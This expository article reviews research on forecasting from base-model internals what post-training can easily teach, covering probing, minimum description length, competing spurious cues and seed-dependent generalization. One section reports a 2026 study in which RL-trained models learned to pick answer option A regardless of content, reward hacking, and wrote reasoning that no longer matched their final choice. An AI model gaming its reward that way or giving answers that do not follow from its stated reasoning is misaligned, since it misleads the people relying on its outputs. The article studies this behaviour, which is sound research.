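# Predicting what post-training can easily teach from base model internals

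## What is predicted, and what counts as a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests or reasons step by step before answering.

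Some behaviours appear after a few dozen examples of post-training, while others take enormous effort or never become fully reliable. It is an open question whether anyone can tell these apart by examining the base model before post-training begins. Post-training uses far less computation than pretraining, which suggests that it relies on what the base model has already learned. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that pretraining the largest versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. The two main stages of post-training took 4.9 and 60, together under 2 per cent of the pretraining figure.

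### From base model to assistant

A base model may have been trained on more than raw web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data that concentrate on mathematics, code and question answering. A last stage adds long documents. The midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. An ability found in such a base model may therefore come from material much like the post-training data.

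Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts x with desired responses y, and training lowers the loss −Σ log p(y|x), which raises the probability of the supplied responses. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as comparing a final answer with the known solution.

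Predictions depend on where the training responses come from, because SFT can train a model on text it would never have written, whereas RL at each step can reinforce only what the model has just produced. Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to estimate how often RL would have a correct answer to reinforce.

Many fine-tuning experiments leave most of the weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. The change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. The method can reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

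### What researchers can read inside a model

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes an internal state for every token position, a list of often thousands of numbers. These are the model's activations. As Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. Two kinds of component do the work in each layer: attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after layer ℓ is

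h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 encodes the input token. Since everything ends up in one sum, a researcher can look for a piece of information as a direction in that space and can add or subtract it by hand.

A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that someone can read from the activations h, often as a direction φ. The projection φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present. Treating features as directions is a useful approximation, but it fails for properties that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reserves the word "feature" for structures that also influence the model's behaviour. The broader definition used here is more convenient for questions about training, because a property that has no influence before training may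 gain some during it.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, which are units within the attention component. One head records the previous token at each position. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so after "A B C A B" the model predicts C.

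Researchers find features in roughly two ways. If they already have a property in mind, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. If they want to find out which features exist, they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary D of directions and approximates each activation as h ≈ Dz, where almost all entries of z are zero. These directions are only candidate features, and a person or another model still has to guess what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

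Steering tests what a direction v does by adding a multiple of it to the activations h during generation, giving h + αv, and observing the output. A common choice for v is the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction causally influences it, but other mechanisms may also produce the behaviour, and steering can disturb other features.

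### Decodable, easy to decode, used

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but the model may not use that property. For example, suppose a toy model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its activation is two numbers, h = (a, b). The value of a is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, while b is +1 for British spelling and −1 for American. The model answers "positive" whenever a is above zero. A probe on b needs only a handful of labelled reviews to identify the spelling every time, yet setting b to zero changes no verdict, because the model does not use the spelling.

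The same two numbers also determine whether ab = +1, meaning that the review is either favourable and British or unfavourable and American, but this property is harder to decode. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer can get all four right, but then it is unclear whether the probe found the property in the model or computed it.

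Showing that a property can be decoded from a model's internal states means little on its own. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematical work finding that the internal states of transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, preserve all the information in the input. If so, a strong enough probe, meaning a classifier trained on those states, could recover almost any property of a text. How easily the property can be decoded is more informative. Extractability measures this by how little data and effort a classifier needs, starting from the pretrained model. Training the same probe on randomly assigned labels can serve as a check. If it does nearly as well on those, its success reflects its own capacity.

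To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to interfere with it. The method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020) takes the direction w that a probe has found and deletes it from the activation,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and then measures how much worse the model does its ordinary task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) spells out two further checks: the loss should exceed what follows from deleting an equal amount of random information, and putting the property back should restore performance. A clear drop is decent evidence of use. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence of disuse, since a real network, unlike the toy, may hold a second copy elsewhere.

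Unused features matter especially for predictions about post-training. The toy model already detects British spelling, so training only has to connect b to the output to make the model flag it. Flagging the combined property ab would require a new computation.

### Cost, robustness and superficiality

"Easy to teach" can mean several things, and studies that seem to disagree are sometimes measuring different ones.

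Cost is the amount of training needed to reach a chosen level of performance. Experimenters fine-tune on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and note where the model gets there, or they count training steps, or they measure how far the weights have moved. These need not agree, as a run may pass over a tiny dataset hundreds of times. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job with the model's help:

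C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program that can use them. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small weight update or only a prompt. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so each program that reaches δ gives an upper bound. The minimum is defined only for a given δ, since a short program may be enough for 60 per cent accuracy even if 90 per cent requires a very long one.

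Robustness is how widely and how long the new behaviour holds. The usual test is out-of-distribution generalization, which means success on kinds of input that the fine-tuning data did not contain. For example, a model trained on two-digit sums is tested on three-digit ones. To test how long the behaviour lasts, researchers continue training the model on unrelated material and check at intervals whether the behaviour is still there. High accuracy on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning is not evidence that the behaviour will generalize or last.

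A change is superficial if the underlying ability is the same as before and the change is easily undone. Researchers test the first condition by trying to elicit the ability from the base model. If a prompt, some steering or very light training brings out the same performance, post-training did not create the ability. They test the second by trying to reverse the change with a few counter-examples, a different prompt or the deletion of one direction, and recording how little it takes. This differs from the robustness test, where the later training is not meant to reverse the change.

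The literature blurs the difference between an easy change and a superficial one. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format and style. Its supporters point to changes in behavior achieved with small datasets, small weight updates or good prompts. These results show that a change was easy to make, which suggests but does not prove that it is superficial. A small update could connect two existing circuits and give the model an ability that no prompt had brought out. A long training run that uses a lot of compute may also produce little more than a change of tone.

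### Metric units and an invented town

A developer might want to teach a model to give all measurements in metric units, or to teach it the history of a fictional town called Ostrel, including its founding year, its mayors and the fire that destroyed its bridge.

A capable base model has read many texts in both metric and imperial units and can convert between them. A probe on its activations could probably identify which system a passage uses, and steering along that direction might make the model write kilometres instead of miles even before post-training. A few dozen examples about distances would probably be enough to teach it to use metric units by default, and the habit would probably extend to quantities the examples never mentioned, such as oven temperatures. The change would also be superficial, because the model would convert no better than before and would still use miles when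 a user asked for them.

Training can't elicit Ostrel's founding year, because nothing in the base model corresponds to it. It has to add each such fact, so the information it must supply grows with the number of facts. Under the program-length measure, the instruction "Answer in metric units." takes 23 characters, or 184 bits without compression, however many questions follow. A hundred dates drawn at random from a thousand possible years take about 10 bits each, or about 1,000 bits in total, and another hundred take about 1,000 more. Robustness is also less certain, since a model that correctly gives the year of the bridge fire may not be able to name the town whose bridge burned in that year.

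The contrast is not absolute, because the base model has read about many real towns and can write convincing town histories. A short fine-tuning run on Ostrel might well produce the right tone with the wrong dates, so forecasters have to specify which part of the behaviour they are predicting.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a base model's internals explain what post-training did to it rest on evidence of very different strength.

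The weakest grade is comparison after training. Researchers compare the base model with the trained one, look for features or circuits that differ or persist, and connect them with the new behaviour. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model as a fixed dictionary for describing how fine-tuning changes the activations. Such work can show that a trained behaviour relies on mechanisms the base model already had. But the investigator knows the outcome before choosing where to look, and rarely examines behaviours that training failed to instil. Barez and colleagues also warn that a feature that seems new may be an old one whose direction has rotated. Going back to an earlier checkpoint does not make the finding a prediction if the researcher learned what to look for from the finished model.

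Correlating the outcome of training with an earlier measurement is better, because the measurement comes before the outcome. A researcher measures a property of several base models, or of one model for several tasks, then trains and checks whether the measurement tracks the outcome. But a researcher who tries twenty measurements is likely to find one that fits by chance. A third factor, such as model size or how often a topic appears in the pretraining text, may also affect both the measurement and the outcome.

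A held-out forecast removes the first of these problems. The researcher fixes the rule on some models or tasks and applies it to others that played no part in choosing it. *TuneAhead* (2026) does this with more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs, most of them on a single model. The test is stronger when the researcher holds out a new family of models than when they hold out new settings for a familiar model, which are easier to predict. It also matters when the information became available. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) separates descriptions of the model and data that exist before training from signals that appear during training, such as the early loss curve. Only predictions based on the former are forecasts in the full sense. If the claim is about internals, the forecast should also be more accurate than one made by prompting the base model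 and scoring its answers.

In an intervention, researchers change the base model's internals, repeat the same post-training and check whether the outcome changes. Yang and Park (2026) do this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by making one model's internal states more like another's before fine-tuning it. Their control model copies only the other model's outputs. Steering a model that has finished training is not a substitute, because it tests what produces the behaviour now and doesn't show what made the behaviour learnable.

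Intervention gives the best evidence of cause, but forecasting is still needed. A feature can affect learning yet account for too little of the variation between models to be a useful predictor. A measurement that is only correlated with the true cause can forecast well, then fail on the first model where that correlation doesn't hold.

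## Which of two competing cues a fine-tuned model adopts

Training data often fit more than one rule. If the correct answer is always the longest option, a model can get full marks by solving the questions or by picking the longest option. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) notes that small training sets in particular may lack the counterexamples that would separate such rules. Without them, which rule a model learns depends on the model and the training method. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) was an early direct test of whether measurements on a pretrained model can forecast which rule it will learn.

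### Rich syntax, crude cues

They started from a puzzle about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers had found detailed grammatical information in BERT's activations. Probes trained on those activations could tell which noun performs an action and which undergoes it with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet when McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". The model relied on the fact that the two sentences contain the same words.

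Word overlap was a good guide in the fine-tuning data, where 90 per cent of the examples with such overlap had the label "entailment". A rule about who did what to whom would have labelled all of these examples correctly, including the other 10 per cent, and the probes suggested that BERT had the information for it.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which cue a model adopts: how extractable each cue is after pretraining, and how often the fine-tuning data show the crude cue failing. To test this, they reduced the problem to two features. The target feature t determines the label, so a rule based on t is always right. The spurious feature s often appears together with t in training but is no guide to the label elsewhere. An example may contain both features, neither, only s or only t. The evidence against s is the spurious-only rate,

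|D_s-only| / |D|,

which is the share of training examples that contain s without t and therefore have the negative label. The training data contain no target-only examples.

One task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature is agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both, because "teachers" agrees with "wound" and "lawyer" is singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only the spurious feature. A model that relies on the singular noun will accept the changed sentence, so the error rate on such sentences measures how much the model depends on the spurious feature.

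### Extractability in bits

The team measured extractability with minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov had introduced to probing in 2020. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a model. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she sends them to Bob one at a time. A label to which the current model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. After each label, both update their copies in the same way, so later labels take fewer bits as the model learns. The total number of bits is small if the model can learn the feature from few examples.

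In practice, experimenters update the classifier in blocks. No trained classifier exists for the first block, so each label there costs one bit if there are two classes, a convention that *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also describes. Each later block is priced by a classifier trained on all the earlier ones:

MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ p_(i−1)(y|x), summed over all examples in blocks i = 2 to B.

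Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p_(i−1) is the prediction of the classifier trained on blocks 1 to i−1. Lovering and colleagues used blocks that roughly double in size, from 0.1 to 25 per cent of the data.

The table works through 160 labels with invented numbers. For simplicity, the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels | Probability, spurious feature | Bits | Probability, target feature | Bits |
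|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Total | 160 | | 15 | | 54 |

By the last block the classifier predicts both features well, but the target has required more than three times as many bits as the spurious feature. The relative extractability of the target, MDL(s)/MDL(t), is about 0.3. A value below 1 means the target is harder to extract than the spurious feature.

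MDL includes both the effort of learning and any uncertainty that remains afterwards, so it is high for random labels even though they contain nothing to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the trained model. They also point out that MDL does not cleanly separate bringing out a latent ability from teaching a new one.

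### Number sequences and English grammar

The team first tested the hypothesis on an LSTM without pretraining. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. The easiest target feature, the presence of the number 1, had an MDL of 0.29 kilobits, and the hardest, a match between the first and last numbers, had one of 397.64 kilobits. The spurious feature had an MDL of about 0.4 kilobits in each case.

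With the easiest target, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the 200,000 training examples were spurious-only, but with the hardest it still failed when a large share of the examples were spurious-only. The figure of 397.64 kilobits is an imprecise measure of difficulty, because overfitting on the small early blocks raised it above the 200 kilobits needed to send the labels at one bit each.

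To test pretrained models, the team generated English sentences from templates. The target features were three grammatical rules: subject-verb agreement, the use of words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and the correct use of gaps, as in "I know what you recognized". Spurious features included sentence length, tense and particular words. Combining target and spurious features gave 20 datasets of about 2,000 examples each. The team fine-tuned BERT and three 2019 models (RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2). For comparison, they trained an LSTM on GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context.

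For each dataset, they tried seven spurious-only rates from 0 to 50 per cent and recorded the lowest at which the model classified the test set almost perfectly. They then computed the rank correlation between this rate and several measures of extractability.

| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
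| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

The negative values in the last column mean that models needed fewer counterexamples the more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used the target even without counterexamples in the training data.

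The strength of the relationship depends on the outcome measure. The first author's online summary, also called *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, correlates the ratio with average test performance instead, and the correlation is 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. The ranking of the four models is therefore not very informative, but the relationship holds for all of them.

BERT and T5 scored above 99 per cent on every target feature when they learned it in isolation, so they were able to learn the features they failed to adopt when few training examples contained the spurious feature without the target. As Lovering and colleagues put it, "one feature may hide the other". A developer who tests only whether a model can learn the desired feature may therefore get a misleading forecast, because the real training data may offer an easier feature.

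### Why the comparison between cues matters

The two cues, s and t, predict mostly the same labels. Once a model predicts most labels from s, the loss is low and the remaining errors provide little training signal for learning t. Which cue the model adopts therefore depends heavily on which it learns first, and that depends on more than how hard t is to learn.

A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes this exact. The label y and a spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and a matches y in a share α of the examples. A linear model receives the input (β_c·y, β_s·a), where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the reliable and spurious cues. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent raises the spurious weight more when

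β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If the spurious cue is three times as strong as the reliable one, it has the early advantage as long as fewer than a third of the examples contradict it. If it is only 1.2 times as strong, contradictions in about 8 per cent of examples are enough to remove that advantage. In this model, the share of contradicting examples needed depends only on the ratio of the two strengths.

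*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result by treating training as compression. In its theory, training favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct its mistakes. The number of bits spent on corrections grows with the size of the dataset. A simple, unreliable rule therefore needs the fewest bits on a small dataset, but a more complex, reliable rule needs fewer once the bits it saves on corrections exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Networks trained on coloured images of digits switched cues as the theory predicts. This suggests that the total number of counterexamples matters as well as their share. Lovering and colleagues varied only the share.

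The grammar experiments support the relative measure less strongly than the theory does. The ratio beats MDL(t) alone for every model, but for RoBERTa and GPT-2 it hardly improves on MDL(s) alone. The choice of datasets may explain this. For every model, the hardest spurious feature required at least 15 times as many bits as the easiest, while the hardest target required at most about nine times as many as the easiest. Because the targets varied less in difficulty, differences in the ratio mostly reflect the spurious feature.

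### What the correlation can support

The team measured MDL without freezing any of the pretrained model's parameters, so each value comes from a series of small fine-tuning runs on a single feature. For MDL(t) in the grammar tasks, those runs taught the model to separate spurious-only sentences from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction that the counterexamples teach in the main experiment. The correlation therefore shows that short runs on each cue separately help to predict the result of training on both together. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't establish that the features were already present in the model's activations.

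A frozen probe would come closer to measuring the internals, but its score would still depend on both what the activations contain and the classifier's biases (Li, 2026, *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*).

The evidence is also correlational, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing causation by training on an intermediate task to change a feature's extractability, then fine-tuning as before, which is similar to Yang and Park's intervention on representations. They also did not fix a prediction rule on some datasets and use it to predict results on the rest. The 20 datasets share three grammatical rules, so they provide fewer than 20 independent tests.

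The training data also never rule out the combined rule "t and s". Examples with both features are positive and examples with neither or only s are negative, so the combined rule labels them all correctly. Only examples with t alone would distinguish it from the target rule, but the team found these hard to generate for English sentences and left them out of the tests. A model that passed may therefore have learned to require both features. In the number task, where target-only tests were possible, the networks learned to recognise the target alongside the spurious feature but did not always recognise it alone.

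### The same test with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with RL. They used a GPT-2 model that had been further trained on film reviews. The model continued the opening of a review, and a second model scored the sentiment of the result. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the target feature, and negative text earned one if it did not. In one task, the target was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to it.

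Across six such tasks, MDL(s)/MDL(t) ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. When training included no spurious-only prompts, models with a higher ratio earned more reward on test prompts where only one of the two features was present. Tasks with a higher ratio also generally needed fewer counterexamples in training for models to do well on spurious-only prompts. The tasks with the most extractable targets needed none. A task based on the word "film" or "movie" had a ratio of 0.65 and needed 1 per cent counterexamples, and the rating task had a ratio of 0.57 and needed 5 per cent. The hardest target, an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt, had a ratio of 0.19 and needed 50 per cent.

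Teaching the model to ignore a crude cue did not reliably teach it to follow the right one on target-only prompts. In the rating task, more counterexamples in training raised the reward on these prompts. With the easiest target, the model did well on them without any counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples did not clearly help. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response for each type of training prompt, which would leave it without a response for new types. The combined rule "t and s" would produce the same failure.

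Under RL, reward also collapsed at high spurious-only rates in the space-counting task, even on prompts with both features, possibly because the model had settled on writing negative text regardless of the prompt. This failure was much milder under supervised training.

These results rest on few tasks, and the researchers designed the two most extreme tasks so that one feature would be almost impossible to extract. They also discarded runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature. They reused the smaller GPT-2 model's MDL values for a larger version, so the similar result for the larger model is weaker evidence.

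### Why simple features have a head start

Some differences in extractability exist before any training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. In the untrained networks, colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Training favoured the properties in the same order. When colour and shape predicted the same label, training one of the networks made shape harder to decode than it had been before. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the cue that a model doesn't adopt. In some of the paper's other experiments, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

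A model's representations can be biased towards the simpler of two features even when it has learned both. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a string of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks output both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the networks were trained on the hard property first.

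They then trained new classifiers on these activations, with labels that both properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy property when both were strong predictors, but used both about equally when they were weak predictors. So even when a model represents two features accurately, its representations can lead later training to favour one of them.

Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible, so they tend to capture features that account for much of the variation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that such tools may miss complex features that matter to the model's behaviour. Attempts to forecast training from a catalogue of features could therefore miss them too.

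But simplicity is only a rough guide. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour first. With some training settings, the small networks ended up slightly favouring the hard property. A forecast needs a measurement on the actual model, since a guess based on which feature looks simple to a person may be wrong.

### Evidence from newer models

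No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Lovering and colleagues' test on a current language model. The original experiment and its RL version used language models from 2018 and 2019, and each task paired one target feature with one spurious feature. Real training data contain many overlapping cues, and current models usually receive written instructions that may make the intended rule easier to follow.

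Newer work shows that the underlying problem persists. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds misleading cues to post-training data in varying proportions, for example by making answers that contain a year more likely to be correct. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the recent experiment closest to the original in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used RL to train instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The correct answer was always option A, so the spurious-only rate, in the earlier terms, was zero.

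On test questions with shuffled answers, many models chose A almost every time. Llama 3.1-8B picked it in 94 per cent of cases and had an accuracy of 31 per cent, compared with 26 per cent and 82 per cent after the same training with shuffled answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer a model's susceptibility from its size alone or from the base model's accuracy. They did not measure the extractability of either cue, so it is unknown whether an MDL ratio would have identified the resistant models in advance.

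Their experiment is also an unusually visible example of an easy feature hiding a harder one. In about 66 per cent of the answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the written reasoning supported the correct solution but the final choice was wrong, usually A. The model could still solve the problems, but because of the training, its choice no longer followed from its solution. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers almost eliminated this mismatch. The 1.5-billion-parameter version recovered less well, and two of its three runs still chose A on about 84 per cent of questions from other subjects.

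Some researchers try to change which cue a model adopts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model briefly to find the examples it learns slowly, then showing the main model more of them. The main model then learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, act on the weight updates instead. They fine-tune a model once, take the dominant direction of the weight change in each adapted layer as the likely spurious factor, and discard the trained weights. They then repeat the fine-tuning, removing the part of each update that lies along that direction. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit with a right-wing slant, which ordinarily shifted its answers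 on unrelated political topics to the right. The method cut this shift by more than half and improved the financial advice. It can thus block a spurious cue during training without deleting the feature from the pretrained model. But it leaves the feature's initial extractability unchanged, so it cannot show whether extractability made the model adopt the cue.

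## Models with the same loss that fine-tune differently

The experiments on competing cues varied the fine-tuning data, whereas Yang and Park varied the base model. They pretrained 278 small models with the same architecture on the same text, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one on the same data to teach it a new task. The models had learned their pretraining data almost equally well, but their accuracy on the part of the new task that required generalization differed by a factor of seven.

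### A world of 5,175 cities

Researchers can't easily say what a good internal representation of a subject would look like in a real language model. An artificial world avoids this problem because they know its true structure. Yang and Park use a world of 5,175 cities, each with two map coordinates. Park (2026) built the first version of it, in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, from 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic.

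The pretraining text consists of geometric statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. Seven tasks generate these statements. In Park's version, the tasks were distance, angle, compass direction, triangle area, perimeter, whether a point lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. The later set includes Manhattan distance, which is measured along a grid, so the two sets may differ. Each city appears only as an identifier, and the model must infer the cities' locations from many statements. Half of the examples introduce temporary places and give their coordinates, but the text never gives the coordinates of a permanent city.

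The new task is to find the signed angle between the line segment from city 1 to city 2 and the one from city 3 to city 4. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The generalization test mixes cities from both groups.

This test is harder because good cross-group accuracy requires a single map of all the cities. Suppose a model has accurate maps of the Americas and of everywhere else, but the first is rotated by 40 degrees relative to the second. The model gets every angle between two American segments right, because the rotation turns both segments equally, but its angle between an American segment and an Asian one is off by 40 degrees.

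Random guessing scores 0.06 on this test, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Models whose pretraining text never related the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

### Equal loss, unequal generalization

The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5 per cent of each other, but their cross-group accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models scored above 0.205, and only 15 reached 0.30, the threshold for a "good" model. Median accuracy was 0.89 on new questions about cities from a single group, and many models that failed the cross-group test did just as well on these questions as models that passed.

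Models with lower loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only −0.41, so loss explained 17 per cent of the variance. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were good, about as many as expected by chance. To compare models at equal loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of them from the checkpoint where each first reached the same held-out loss. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final checkpoints, so most of the ranking was already settled at that point in pretraining.

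When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74 per cent of the variance in the results, so chance during fine-tuning mattered less. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. To separate the two, the researchers combined the initial weights of ten models with the data orders of the same ten. A model's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. They ran each combination only once, but the result suggests that a good model comes from a particular pairing of initial weights and data order.

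Loss also does not fully predict how larger models fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares language models with up to about a billion parameters that differ only in weight decay, a pretraining setting that keeps weights small. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar losses differed in accuracy, and a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse. Unlike the 278 models, which differ only by chance, these models were deliberately trained differently.

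### Supplying the right map

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their representations of the cities, which they read from the activations after the fifth of six layers. To test whether a correct map is enough for a model to generalize, they gave some models the cities' true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. They used a learned linear function to turn each city's two coordinates into a vector, then added it to the residual stream at the city's last identifier token, at every layer after the first.

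Adding each city's coordinates as a vector raised cross-group accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. The vector could have helped simply by marking each city as a distinct object, so control models received shuffled coordinates that gave each city the same wrong position throughout. These models reached 0.87 on questions about a single group but only 0.17 on the cross-group test, no better than models without coordinates, which indicates that the gain came from the correct geometry.

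This experiment used a separate implementation with eight pretraining tasks, so its scores can't be compared with those of the 278 models. It also changed pretraining itself, so it shows that a model with the right map can generalize, but not that differences in maps explain why some ordinary models do better than others.

### Copying internal states and copying outputs

Representation distillation tests that explanation more directly. It takes a model that generalizes well, called the teacher, and trains a poor model to match its internal states. The added loss is the squared distance between their layer-5 activations on the same text x:

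L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖².

In the first stage, the poor model continues training on ordinary pretraining text with this loss added. In the second, it trains on the angle task with the same loss still added. The control is standard distillation, in which the poor model learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The table shows cross-group accuracy for two poor models.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
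|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Matching the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Matching outputs, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Matching internal states, then plain fine-tuning | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Matching internal states before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Matching outputs brought the models' predictions closer to the teacher's but did not improve generalization. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, fell from 0.060 to 0.026 for model A and from 0.095 to 0.021 for model B. Two models can therefore agree closely on the pretraining text and still differ in what fine-tuning can teach them.

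The fourth row weakens the conclusion about base models. When Yang and Park removed the teacher before fine-tuning, neither model exceeded 0.205. Most of the gain required the teacher's activations during fine-tuning as well, perhaps because plain fine-tuning soon overwrites the copied map. Even with the full procedure, the models stayed far below the 0.90 that the true coordinates made possible.

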